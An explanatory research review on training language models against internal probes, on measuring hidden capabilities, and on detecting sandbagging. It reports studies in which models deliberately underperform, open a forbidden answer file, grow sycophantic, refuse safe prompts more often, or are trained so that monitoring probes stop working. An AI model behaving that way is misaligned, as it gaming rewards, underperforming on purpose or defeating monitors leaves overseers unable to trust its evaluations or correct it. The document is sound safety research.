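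Such answers are harmless, so the low score is correct. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints, but a large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, was broken text such as endless repetitions or a list of bare numbers. Broken text also counts as harmless, but it gives no explanation to a user who sent a borderline request. The models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, so the damage seems to be largely confined to harmful requests. Answers in the honesty runs stayed coherent.

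In another of these recipes, a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", even though the answer as a whole was benign. The probe may therefore be partly detecting a text's topic or vocabulary rather than harmful intent, and a good AUROC on a dataset of harmful and benign answers doesn't rule this out.

Libon and colleagues also tested how robust the change was. Repeating the abliteration procedure barely affected models trained with updated probes, which don't depend on refusals, but it raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which does, from 0.09 to 0.76. However, little of the change from probe training appeared to last through further training. After a short round of fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the polytope-trained Llama rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary model stayed at about 0.12.

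A common alternative to probe training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. On Mistral, probe training balanced harmlessness and general ability better than DPO when examples were scarce, but the two methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs. This suggests that probe training needs fewer labels, and that DPO can match it when given enough of them.

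### What happens to the first probe

A new probe that works after training is reassuring only to people who fit a new probe. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reran the harmfulness experiment and tested whether the probe fitted before training still worked. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods of this kind and so has a stake in the answer. Most of their harmfulness results come from a single random seed.

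The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe was frozen or refitted. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was down to 0.30, meaning it scored harmful answers below benign ones in about 70% of pairs. A uniform shift in the scores would not change their order, so the direction that separates harmful from benign text must have changed as well.

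Fel and colleagues trace the damage to the route by which the score enters training. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and $z_\theta(y)$ the score that the probe gives to the model's activations on that answer. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[z_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)\big].$$

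The first part makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second changes the activations on an answer so that the same text gets a lower score. Libon and colleagues' loss uses the second part. If the score serves only as a reward, training uses the first part, and the model can improve its score only by writing something different.

One of Fel and colleagues' rewards applies a fixed probe to the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model while that copy processes text written by the model being trained. A given text therefore gets the same score throughout training, which isn't guaranteed when a fixed probe is applied to the changing model itself. The probe's direction is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones.

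| Training signal | Harmfulness, Mistral / Llama | Original probe's AUROC | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 91% / 89% |
| Updated probe in the loss | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 91% / 86% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 67% / 81% |

The reward made the models much less harmful and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models refused more safe requests. Fel and colleagues accepted only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts. The Mistral checkpoint they chose answered exactly 80% of that set, but 67% of the safe prompts that were not used to select it.

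Using the frozen copy doesn't eliminate Goodhart effects either. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which get low harmfulness scores but are useless. Training was now lowering the scores by distorting the text rather than the activations, which is some improvement because a person can read the text.

To check the role of the gradient, Fel and colleagues took a loss that acted only through the text and added a term that applied the original probe, held fixed, to the model's own activations. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. This is the most direct evidence that training through a probe worsens the probe's performance, though it again comes from one seed.

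### A penalty on peeking

The same pattern appeared in a task with a correct solution. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a number puzzle and a file containing the target number, and told it not to open the file. The reward depended only on whether the model solved the puzzle and how quickly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

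They then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward. An attempt's score was the highest score among its tokens, measured relative to the other attempts at the same stage. Peeking nearly disappeared, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Subtracting a score along a random direction had no such effect, so the effect depended on what the probe measured.

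These figures are averages over three seeds. Training reduced peeking even when gradients passed through the probe, but in that case the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. Without those gradients, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A refitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case. Training can evidently improve a model's behaviour while making the probe that monitors it unreliable. A frozen probe can also indicate good behaviour when the model isn't behaving well.

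The effect also carried over to a chess task the models had never trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The starting model opened the file in 30% of attempts, and ordinary training on the number puzzle raised this to 99%. The models trained with an internal penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. This result is the closest here to a test of generalisation in the sense of performance on new inputs, and the probe-based reward passed it.

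### Penalising use instead of presence

Fel and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a model expresses and one that it relies on. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so removing the concept of harmfulness altogether would be a mistake. They therefore also tried penalising reliance, measured as how much an output would change if the activations moved along the concept's direction.

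One experiment targeted sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. Preference training made OLMo 3 markedly more sycophantic, although a judge model found less than 1% of the training answers sycophantic. Filtering the data hardly helped. Another approach added a penalty that grew as the preference for one answer over another depended more on a sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its level before preference training, while benchmark scores improved about as much as usual. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, but a refitted probe's AUROC remained perfect.

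Experiments on image classifiers show why refitting has to be frequent. Fel and colleagues trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. When they penalised a fixed background direction, the network began to encode the background along a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the worst-off group of test images (such as land birds over water) rose from about 85% to 95%.

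A refitted linear probe can miss information that is still there. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with the same sign when a concept is present and opposite signs when it is absent. This is the parity problem with two positions. Each activation averages zero whether or not the concept is present, so no linear probe can separate the two cases, but the product of the activations separates them perfectly. When Fel and colleagues removed all linear traces of the background at one layer of an image network, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer and a non-linear probe had over 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

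They therefore grade monitoring by how much of the original detector has to change before it works. The grades run from the same probe to a refitted linear probe, a non-linear probe, a different layer and a different model. "The concept is still detectable" may mean any of these. In the language-model experiments, a refitted linear probe was enough.

### Reducing toxicity in a smaller model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared the two routes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They trained probes on the model's average activations while it replied to toxic comments, using labels from a separate text classifier.

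In the first method, the model writes five replies to each comment. The probe picks the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trains the model to prefer the least toxic one. No gradient passes through the probe. In the baseline, the text classifier picks the two replies instead.

| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
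| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was 23% before training, and all three versions reduced it. The last two columns are AUROC values. The held-out probes were made before training and not used in it. Surprisingly, their performance fell most when training used a text classifier instead of a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer outputs that a probe scores highly encourages it to keep the features the probe reads. The results of Fel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the probes kept working because no gradient reached them. Neither explanation fully accounts for the decline under the text classifier.

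The difference between 11% and 14% toxicity may not need much explaining. Wehner and Fritz ran one seed and tested 100 prompts, so the difference is three replies. The text classifier also had an advantage in the second column, because it was used both to select the training pairs and to score the results. Still, the decline suggests that ordinary training on outputs can also make a probe less accurate.

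The second method resembles Libon and colleagues' frozen runs. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss as a penalty. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, again a difference of three replies. The original probes became slightly less accurate, and retraining restored their accuracy. This is consistent with a model being able to evade a frozen probe, but the main loss trained the model to imitate toxic text throughout, and the penalty may have been too weak to offset that.

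With retraining, ten probes worked little better than one. Libon and colleagues likewise found that the number of probes in the polytope made only a modest difference, while refitting them made a large one.

### The dispute over training on internals

Some people who work on AI safety think that nobody should train a model this way. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay. He would train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on the tools that analyse that process. Developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

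Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them about language models, unless the tools eventually become good enough to detect every bad thought. His defence covers a different design, modelled on the human brain. People feel rewarded when they believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain must have some way of using the content of beliefs to determine reward.

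On his account this doesn't corrupt the beliefs, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, so nothing pushes the beliefs directly towards a form that the reading mechanism would misjudge.

In February 2026 Byrnes added a qualification. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off a detector and one that doesn't. Nothing in his design creates the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will reinforce it. The system might also reach the second plan gradually, through plans that set off the detector a little less each time.

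A reward from a frozen copy achieves part of the separation Byrnes describes. The trained model can't change how the copy scores a given text, and the original probe stayed mostly accurate. His qualification also applies, because the moralising answers that appear after long training are texts that happen to score well on the detector. The trained model itself has no division between beliefs and desires. The same weights that change what it writes can also change how it represents things, which may be why Mistral's original probe lost some accuracy even with a frozen copy.

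Neel Nanda, the first author of the progress-measure study on modular addition, thinks research on such methods is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree with him that both the benefits and the risks need empirical study. There is a good general argument for this research. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and it isn't obvious why stand-ins computed from activations should be forbidden when those computed from outputs are accepted. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify inside the model. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so even an imperfect probe may be good enough if behaving well is easier than disguising bad behaviour.

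The usual reply is that these tools are valuable because they provide a detector that training has not touched. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the activations for signs that the good behaviour is a pretence. A developer who trains on the activations and then finds nothing wrong can't tell whether training removed the problem or only hid it from the detector. Supporters of the research answer that a model's internals can be monitored in more than one way, so if a linear probe stops working, a non-linear probe or one for a related concept may still work.

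In the experiments, training against a frozen probe failed in the way critics had predicted. Frequent refitting worked better and left the concept readable, although some supporters of the research had considered it more dangerous because it might eventually make a concept unreadable by any probe. When Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe from scratch at every step, a few later layers did become harder to read. But their runs lasted only 50 steps, and Fel and colleagues' longest harmfulness runs lasted a few hundred, so the results provide little evidence about the much longer training of a commercial model.

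Refitting a probe also requires labelled examples. For toxicity or harmfulness, a person or a classifier can supply the labels by reading the text. Libon and colleagues could label their deception examples because they knew which answers came from a model instructed to deceive. Nobody has such labels for a model that deceives on its own initiative and leaves no trace in what it writes, so refitting is a much weaker remedy in the case where people would most like to rely on activations.

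*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes allowing a company to train a model on tools such as probes, provided that it evaluates the version from before that training, trusts the new version no more than the old one, and makes both equally available. The post's main concern is the effect of repeating this training. Suppose each round of capability training produces ten new kinds of bad behaviour, and a probe detects nine of them, which are then trained away. After twenty rounds, twenty kinds remain, and the probe detects none of them. Evaluating the old version would avoid relying on a compromised probe, but it could not reveal a behaviour that first appeared in the new version.

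## Measuring competence that a model does not show

Ordinary tests record what a model does, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know what it could do. Cognitive scientists distinguish in the same way between people's performance and their competence. A bilingual person may use one language nearly all the time and still be competent in the other. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to neural networks in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*.

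*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests an informal definition of what it means for a language model to have an ability. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a researcher testing translation from French may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has tried.

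A model's outputs can understate its ability for several reasons. The final layer may not yet use what earlier layers have learned. The prompt may not elicit the ability, as when language models did poorly on several tasks in the BIG-Bench collection until researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

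Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy on held-out labelled examples. They treat high accuracy as evidence that the activations contain the relevant information, but the probe may have learned the task itself during fitting.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A probe can do well on this task without any grammatical information. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that simply learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb".

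Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise which tag belongs to which word. They then calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points.

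| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gives higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first.

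Limiting a probe's capacity makes memorising harder, but it can also hide real structure. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7, so it did slightly better on the random version. Stronger weight decay raised selectivity to 6.2 but lowered accuracy on the real task from 92.3% to 90.5%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from information that ELMo does encode. A linear probe also misses anything that the activations encode non-linearly, as in the earlier example where only the product of two activations revealed a concept.

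Selectivity also has problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that words are easy to identify from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible solver only memorises each word's tag.

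That work proposes information gain as a rival criterion. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and information gain have very similar errors when both use the probe's loss. In its experiments on three languages, selectivity based on accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16 with information gain based on loss. But switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, so the choice between accuracy and loss seems to matter about as much as the choice of criterion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another alternative, which avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity.

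### Separating the representation from the readout

A probe on the last hidden layer does the same job as the network's own final layer, so the two can be compared directly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write a network as

$$f(x) = W\,\phi_\theta(x),$$

where $\phi_\theta$ is everything up to the last hidden layer and *W* is the final linear layer. They call the output of $\phi_\theta$ the representation and *W* the readout. If the representation is good and the readout is poor, the network contains more than its answers show.

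| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical dimension | Activations grouped by correct answer | Number of dimensions needed to keep the groups separable |
| Group geometry | The same activations | Size, dimensionality and alignment of the groups |
| Probe gap | Activations, correct answers and the network's answers | Accuracy of a linear probe minus accuracy of the network |
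| Kernel alignment | Activations and correct answers | How far inputs with the same answer have similar activations |

The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which a straight boundary still separates the groups in about half of random projections of the activations. A lower value is better. This measure can reveal differences that probe accuracy misses. For example, if two groups of points in a plane have centres at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis and a horizontal standard deviation of 1, the best boundary classifies about 97.7% of points correctly, whatever the vertical spread. After projection onto a diagonal line, the accuracy is still 97.7% with a vertical standard deviation of 0.1 but only 58% with one of 10. The arrangement with the smaller vertical spread is more robust because almost any direction separates the groups.

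Chou and colleagues applied the measures to modular addition, parity and the composition of permutations, using MLPs and transformers. Depending on the task and network, about 5% to 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. Representations were therefore improving during the plateau in test accuracy. Kernel alignment was higher on training inputs than on test inputs in this period, which suggests that updates to the readout favoured the training examples.

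Researchers can compute these measures without knowing the mechanism, whereas they must know the key frequencies to compute restricted loss. But they still need correct answers, including those to the test questions if they want to follow progress on new inputs. The measures can help explain a test score but can't replace the test.

A delayed rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model was gaining hidden competence beforehand. Liu and colleagues reported grokking in networks that started with unusually large weights and were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. When Chou and colleagues reproduced this result, probe accuracy fell and critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared, and so did the early fall in probe accuracy and rise in critical dimension.

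Their clearest case of an underused representation is a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. A linear probe was more accurate on clean labels than the network, on both training and test images. However, a probe trained on correct labels has an advantage over a readout trained on noisy ones, so the gap measures hidden competence only if both learn from the same labels.

More generally, the gap can grow because the probe supplies a missing step. If the activations contain products of the sines and cosines of two numbers, a probe may only need to learn how to combine them. Chou and colleagues used strong weight decay to discourage memorising but report no control task. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would show how much it can learn without a trained representation. They also examined only the last hidden layer, so the gap can be zero even when a skill is present,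 because later layers might scramble information that a probe could have read from earlier ones.

### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can act on it. An intervention tests this more directly. Researchers change the activations or the model's internal representation of a prompt, then score the model's output.

Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. A separate classifier judged the size and colour of each image. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. When the researchers added the model's own component for "blue" to its internal representation of the prompt, all the runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Prompts that asked for a more intense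 blue than those used in training also worked from about the same point.

The timing makes it less likely that the intervention alone produced the answer. Neither method worked on earlier checkpoints, although both could have pushed those towards blue just as hard. In another test, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that processes prompts and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. With this part inserted, checkpoints from about the same point in training onwards produced the right images, so after 6,000 steps the model mainly lacked a link between the prompt and an ability it already had.

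A similar pattern appeared with photographs of celebrities. A model that had seen no women with hats failed to generate them from ordinary prompts even after two million training steps, but generated them when interventions were used. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic images, and the method assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the model.

A model that lacks the competence can still get a high intervention score if the intervention supplies the answer. Pushing far enough in a "blue" direction might make the model colour any shape blue, and a team that tries thousands of directions may find one that happens to produce the right output. Useful controls would be to make random changes of the same size and to apply the chosen change to a model that never learned the concept. A model that has the competence can also get a low score if the team pushes in the wrong direction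 or at the wrong layer.

### Bringing out an ability with a little training

Elicitation by fine-tuning means briefly training a model on demonstrations of a task and measuring how much its accuracy rises on other examples. To find out when this works, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models with abilities that were hidden but known to exist. They built password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a weaker model otherwise. The researchers applied the elicitation methods without the password, and used the password to measure what the model could actually do.

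The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, because each answer carries little information, at most two bits when there are four options.

The main risk of training a model to reveal a skill is that the training teaches the skill instead. The amount of training data helps to distinguish these cases. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so if training on it greatly improves accuracy on unrelated programming problems, the model must already have had most of the ability. After training on 50,000 solutions, the same improvement could easily come from new learning.

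A comparison model provides a second check. It should score about as well as the suspect model before training and have no hidden ability, as far as anyone can establish. Both models then get the same demonstrations:

$$\text{excess gain} = \Delta_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta_{\text{comparison}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy. If the suspect rises from 40% to 70% and the comparison model from 40% to 45%, the excess is 25 points. If both rise to 70%, the training probably taught the skill, or at least the expected format. Even a large excess isn't proof, because the suspect may simply learn faster.

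Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate, so the demonstrations could teach them very little. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain can therefore come from disturbing the lock, even when the demonstrations are no better than the model's visible performance.

Elicitation can also fail to reveal an ability that a model has. Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised the locked model's performance above the mediocre model's, but often left it far below what the locked model achieved with the password. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning could recover much of the hidden performance, but only if the locked model sometimes found good answers on its own. In small transformers on a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much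 data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Password-locked models may also be an easy case. They follow a simple rule, and their hidden skill was trained shortly before the lock, so it may be easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance can only be judged against the model's ability, which may be unknown. In its own test, an answer counts as sandbagged only if it is wrong and another language model, after reading the full transcript, judges the error deliberate. This test would probably miss sandbagging by a model that left no trace of its reasons in the transcript.

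Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging produces false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly confessed on 3 of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6.

Another method, borrowed from clinical psychology, is to check whether someone scores worse than they would by guessing. On a test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing should get about a quarter right. A score of 10 or fewer out of 100 would happen by chance about once in 7,000 attempts, so it suggests that the person knows many of the answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation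 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), studies this tendency as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. Below-chance accuracy would be good evidence of sandbagging, but a model that doesn't score below chance may still be sandbagging.

The most realistic test so far is a game organised by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the models that were underperforming.

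In the first phase of the final game, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using deception probes. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly judged all three benign models to be sandbagging. In the second phase, it could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. This training revealed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The game had too few models and only one blue team, so it can't give reliable error rates.

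Probes worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false positives in response to the benign models' odd habits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in an overview that such probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

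Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It was also the blue team's best detection method, but it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it because it sometimes improved benign models too. The demonstration helped only if it came from a test on which the model was underperforming, and Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found little benefit from examples outside the locked tasks. An evaluator who does not know which tests a model is underperforming on might therefore need demonstrations for every test. Taylor and colleagues still recommend this kind of training for now, so that evaluators at least see the model's full ability.

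The red team made all the sandbagging models in the final game by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct directly to underperform. A model that decides during its reasoning to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it could reveal its plan, or harder, because it might resist training.

### When the score becomes a training target

Developers might use any of these scores to steer training, either to increase competence or to get evidence that a dangerous ability is gone. None of the experiments above trained a model directly on the probe gap or the elicitation gain, so most predictions about the effects of doing so are inferences.

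Suppose a team wants a model to use everything it has learned, and adds a penalty on the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own. If the probe's accuracy is 90% and the model's is 60%, the gap is 30 points. Training could close it by raising the model's accuracy to 90%, or by damaging the representation until the probe's accuracy falls to 60%. The penalty is zero in both cases, and nobody has established which outcome training would favour.

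Rewarding high probe accuracy has a different weakness. A linear probe refitted on the last hidden layer with the training labels does almost the same job as the existing final layer, so rewarding its training accuracy adds little that the ordinary loss doesn't already provide. In tests on probes that detect harmfulness, optimising with gradients through a fixed probe made the probe less accurate. Probes for competence would probably become less accurate in the same way, but this is untested.

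For dangerous abilities, a developer would aim for a small elicitation gain, and might keep training until a few demonstrations no longer improve the model's performance on tasks such as those related to weapons. This could mean that the ability is gone, or that it now takes more data to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues' toy experiment gives some support to the second possibility, because the way they locked a model changed how much data was needed to unlock it, but they didn't optimise for resistance to elicitation. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that shallow attempts to remove dangerous abilities could accidentally cause sandbagging.

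The closest test of added pressure is a comparison of the auditing game's two rounds. In the trial round, the red team made only a token effort, and reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although these methods missed one sandbagger. In the final round, the red team set out to defeat the blue team, and the same methods produced many false alarms and missed a sandbagger, even though the blue team had four times as many hours. This pressure came from people choosing how to train the models, and the rounds used different models and tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if gradient descent optimised a loss that included a detection score.

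Researchers could run a direct experiment on a password-locked model by training it until demonstrations no longer raised its score, then supplying the password. If accuracy returned to its former level, the training would have made the ability harder to elicit without removing it.

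## Checks to make before trusting an internal measure

Supplying the password to a locked model is a good test because the researchers already know what the model can do. An internal measure also needs to be tested against known answers, starting with networks that a team knows generalise well or badly. The table lists five checks in the order to run them.

| Check | What to run | Result that fails the measure | What a pass cannot show |
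|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Networks that generalise and networks that only memorise | Both kinds get similar readings | Whether the measure can rank networks of similar quality |
| Harmless changes | Rescaled weights, another optimiser, a later checkpoint | The reading shifts as much as between good and bad networks | Whether it responds to generalisation at all |
| Pushes both ways | Training that improves the measure, training that worsens it, and a placebo | Improving it does not raise test accuracy | Whether another way of improving it would work |
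| Rising pressure | The same optimisation at several strengths | The measure improves while test accuracy stalls or falls | What happens beyond the strongest pressure tested |
| Held-out evidence | Labelled data or a second measure that no decision has used | The new evidence contradicts the first measure | Whether the two share an error |

A team that will only read the measure can skip the third and fourth checks. A team that will use it to choose among finished runs can skip only the third. Every team should write down beforehand what counts as a failure, because it is easy to find a plausible excuse for a bad result afterwards.

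### Networks with known answers

A network that fits random labels has learned nothing that could help it with new inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2016 that common image networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly even when every image has a random label (recounted in Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*). Ordinary training takes about as long to fit the random labels as the correct ones.

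The first check is to train several networks on correct labels and several on random labels, all to 100% training accuracy, and compute the measure for each. On CIFAR-10, the random-label networks should classify about 10% of new images correctly. The measure fails if its values for the two groups overlap heavily or if they predict better generalisation for the random-label networks.

Distance from the starting weights is a simple measure, but it doesn't reliably distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones. Liu and colleagues calculated it as a fraction of the size of the final weights. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, it was 0.95 with correct labels and 0.87 with random ones on CIFAR-10. The order reversed on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar photographs, where it was 0.84 with correct labels and 0.94 with random ones.

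A measure could pass this check just by detecting that the labels are noisy. Liu and colleagues' main experiment provides a harder test, because its networks fit the same correct labels but generalise very differently. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy and gave each copy its own random label. They trained a network until it fit all the copies, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives the average test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over five runs. Training accuracy was always nearly 100%.

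| Added to plain SGD | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Penalty on squared weight norm | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum (part of each step carries over into the next) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A measure fails if it rates the 56% network as highly as the 85% network. The recipe can also produce a series of networks with progressively lower test accuracy, because with plain SGD, accuracy fell as the number of random copies per image increased, steeply at first and then more gradually. A useful measure should rank those networks by test accuracy.

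Weight norm and path norm did well here. On ResNet-50, both were larger for the networks that generalised badly. But these networks had also trained for longer, on many more images, and their final weights were still close to the random-label solution, so a measure may reflect this training history rather than generalisation. A better control would give the networks that generalised well an equally long first stage of training on the same image copies, with correct labels.

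As the last row of the table shows, standard training settings completely undo the bad start, so a team has to switch those settings off to get its bad networks. The check then uses networks unlike the ones the team wants to judge.

### Changes that should make no difference

Path norm does much worse on the second check, as Zhang and Louis showed in their fragility audit by switching optimisers.

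A team can make some harmless changes without retraining, such as rescaling neighbouring layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, or multiplying the logits by ten. Other changes, such as a different seed, optimiser or learning rate, require new runs, and the team should keep only pairs of networks with nearly equal test accuracy. It should also repeat the reading at later checkpoints and decline to rank settings if too few give usable readings, as Truong's audit of grokking measures does.

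These shifts can be judged against the gap between good and bad networks found in the first check. Suppose average confidence on new images is 0.95 for good networks and 0.80 for bad ones, a gap of 0.15. If multiplying the logits raises a bad network's confidence by 0.12, a change unrelated to generalisation covers 80% of the gap, and the measure should fail.

A measure that never changes, such as the number of weights, passes this check, so this check can't replace the first one. If a measure fails, the team may be able to fix the problem by comparing only runs that share an optimiser, or by dividing the logits by their average size before computing confidence. The team should then repeat the first check, since the fix could also remove the information that made the measure useful.

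### Pushing the measure in both directions

The third check tests what happens when someone changes the measure, which a stable correlation does not show. The team trains four matched groups of networks from the same starting weights. One group trains with a loss term that improves the measure, and another with a term that worsens it by about the same amount. A third gets a placebo term of equal strength, such as a penalty on random directions, and the last trains normally. The team then compares the four groups' accuracy on fresh labelled data.

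If pushing the measure in the better direction raises accuracy, pushing it in the worse direction lowers accuracy, and the placebo has no effect, the measure is worth trying as a target. If only the push that worsens the measure has an effect, as in Xu's experiments on modular arithmetic, the property may be necessary but a poor target. If both pushes lower accuracy, ordinary training probably already gives the measure a good value. If neither push changes accuracy, the measure may still be worth monitoring, but there is no reason to add it to the loss.

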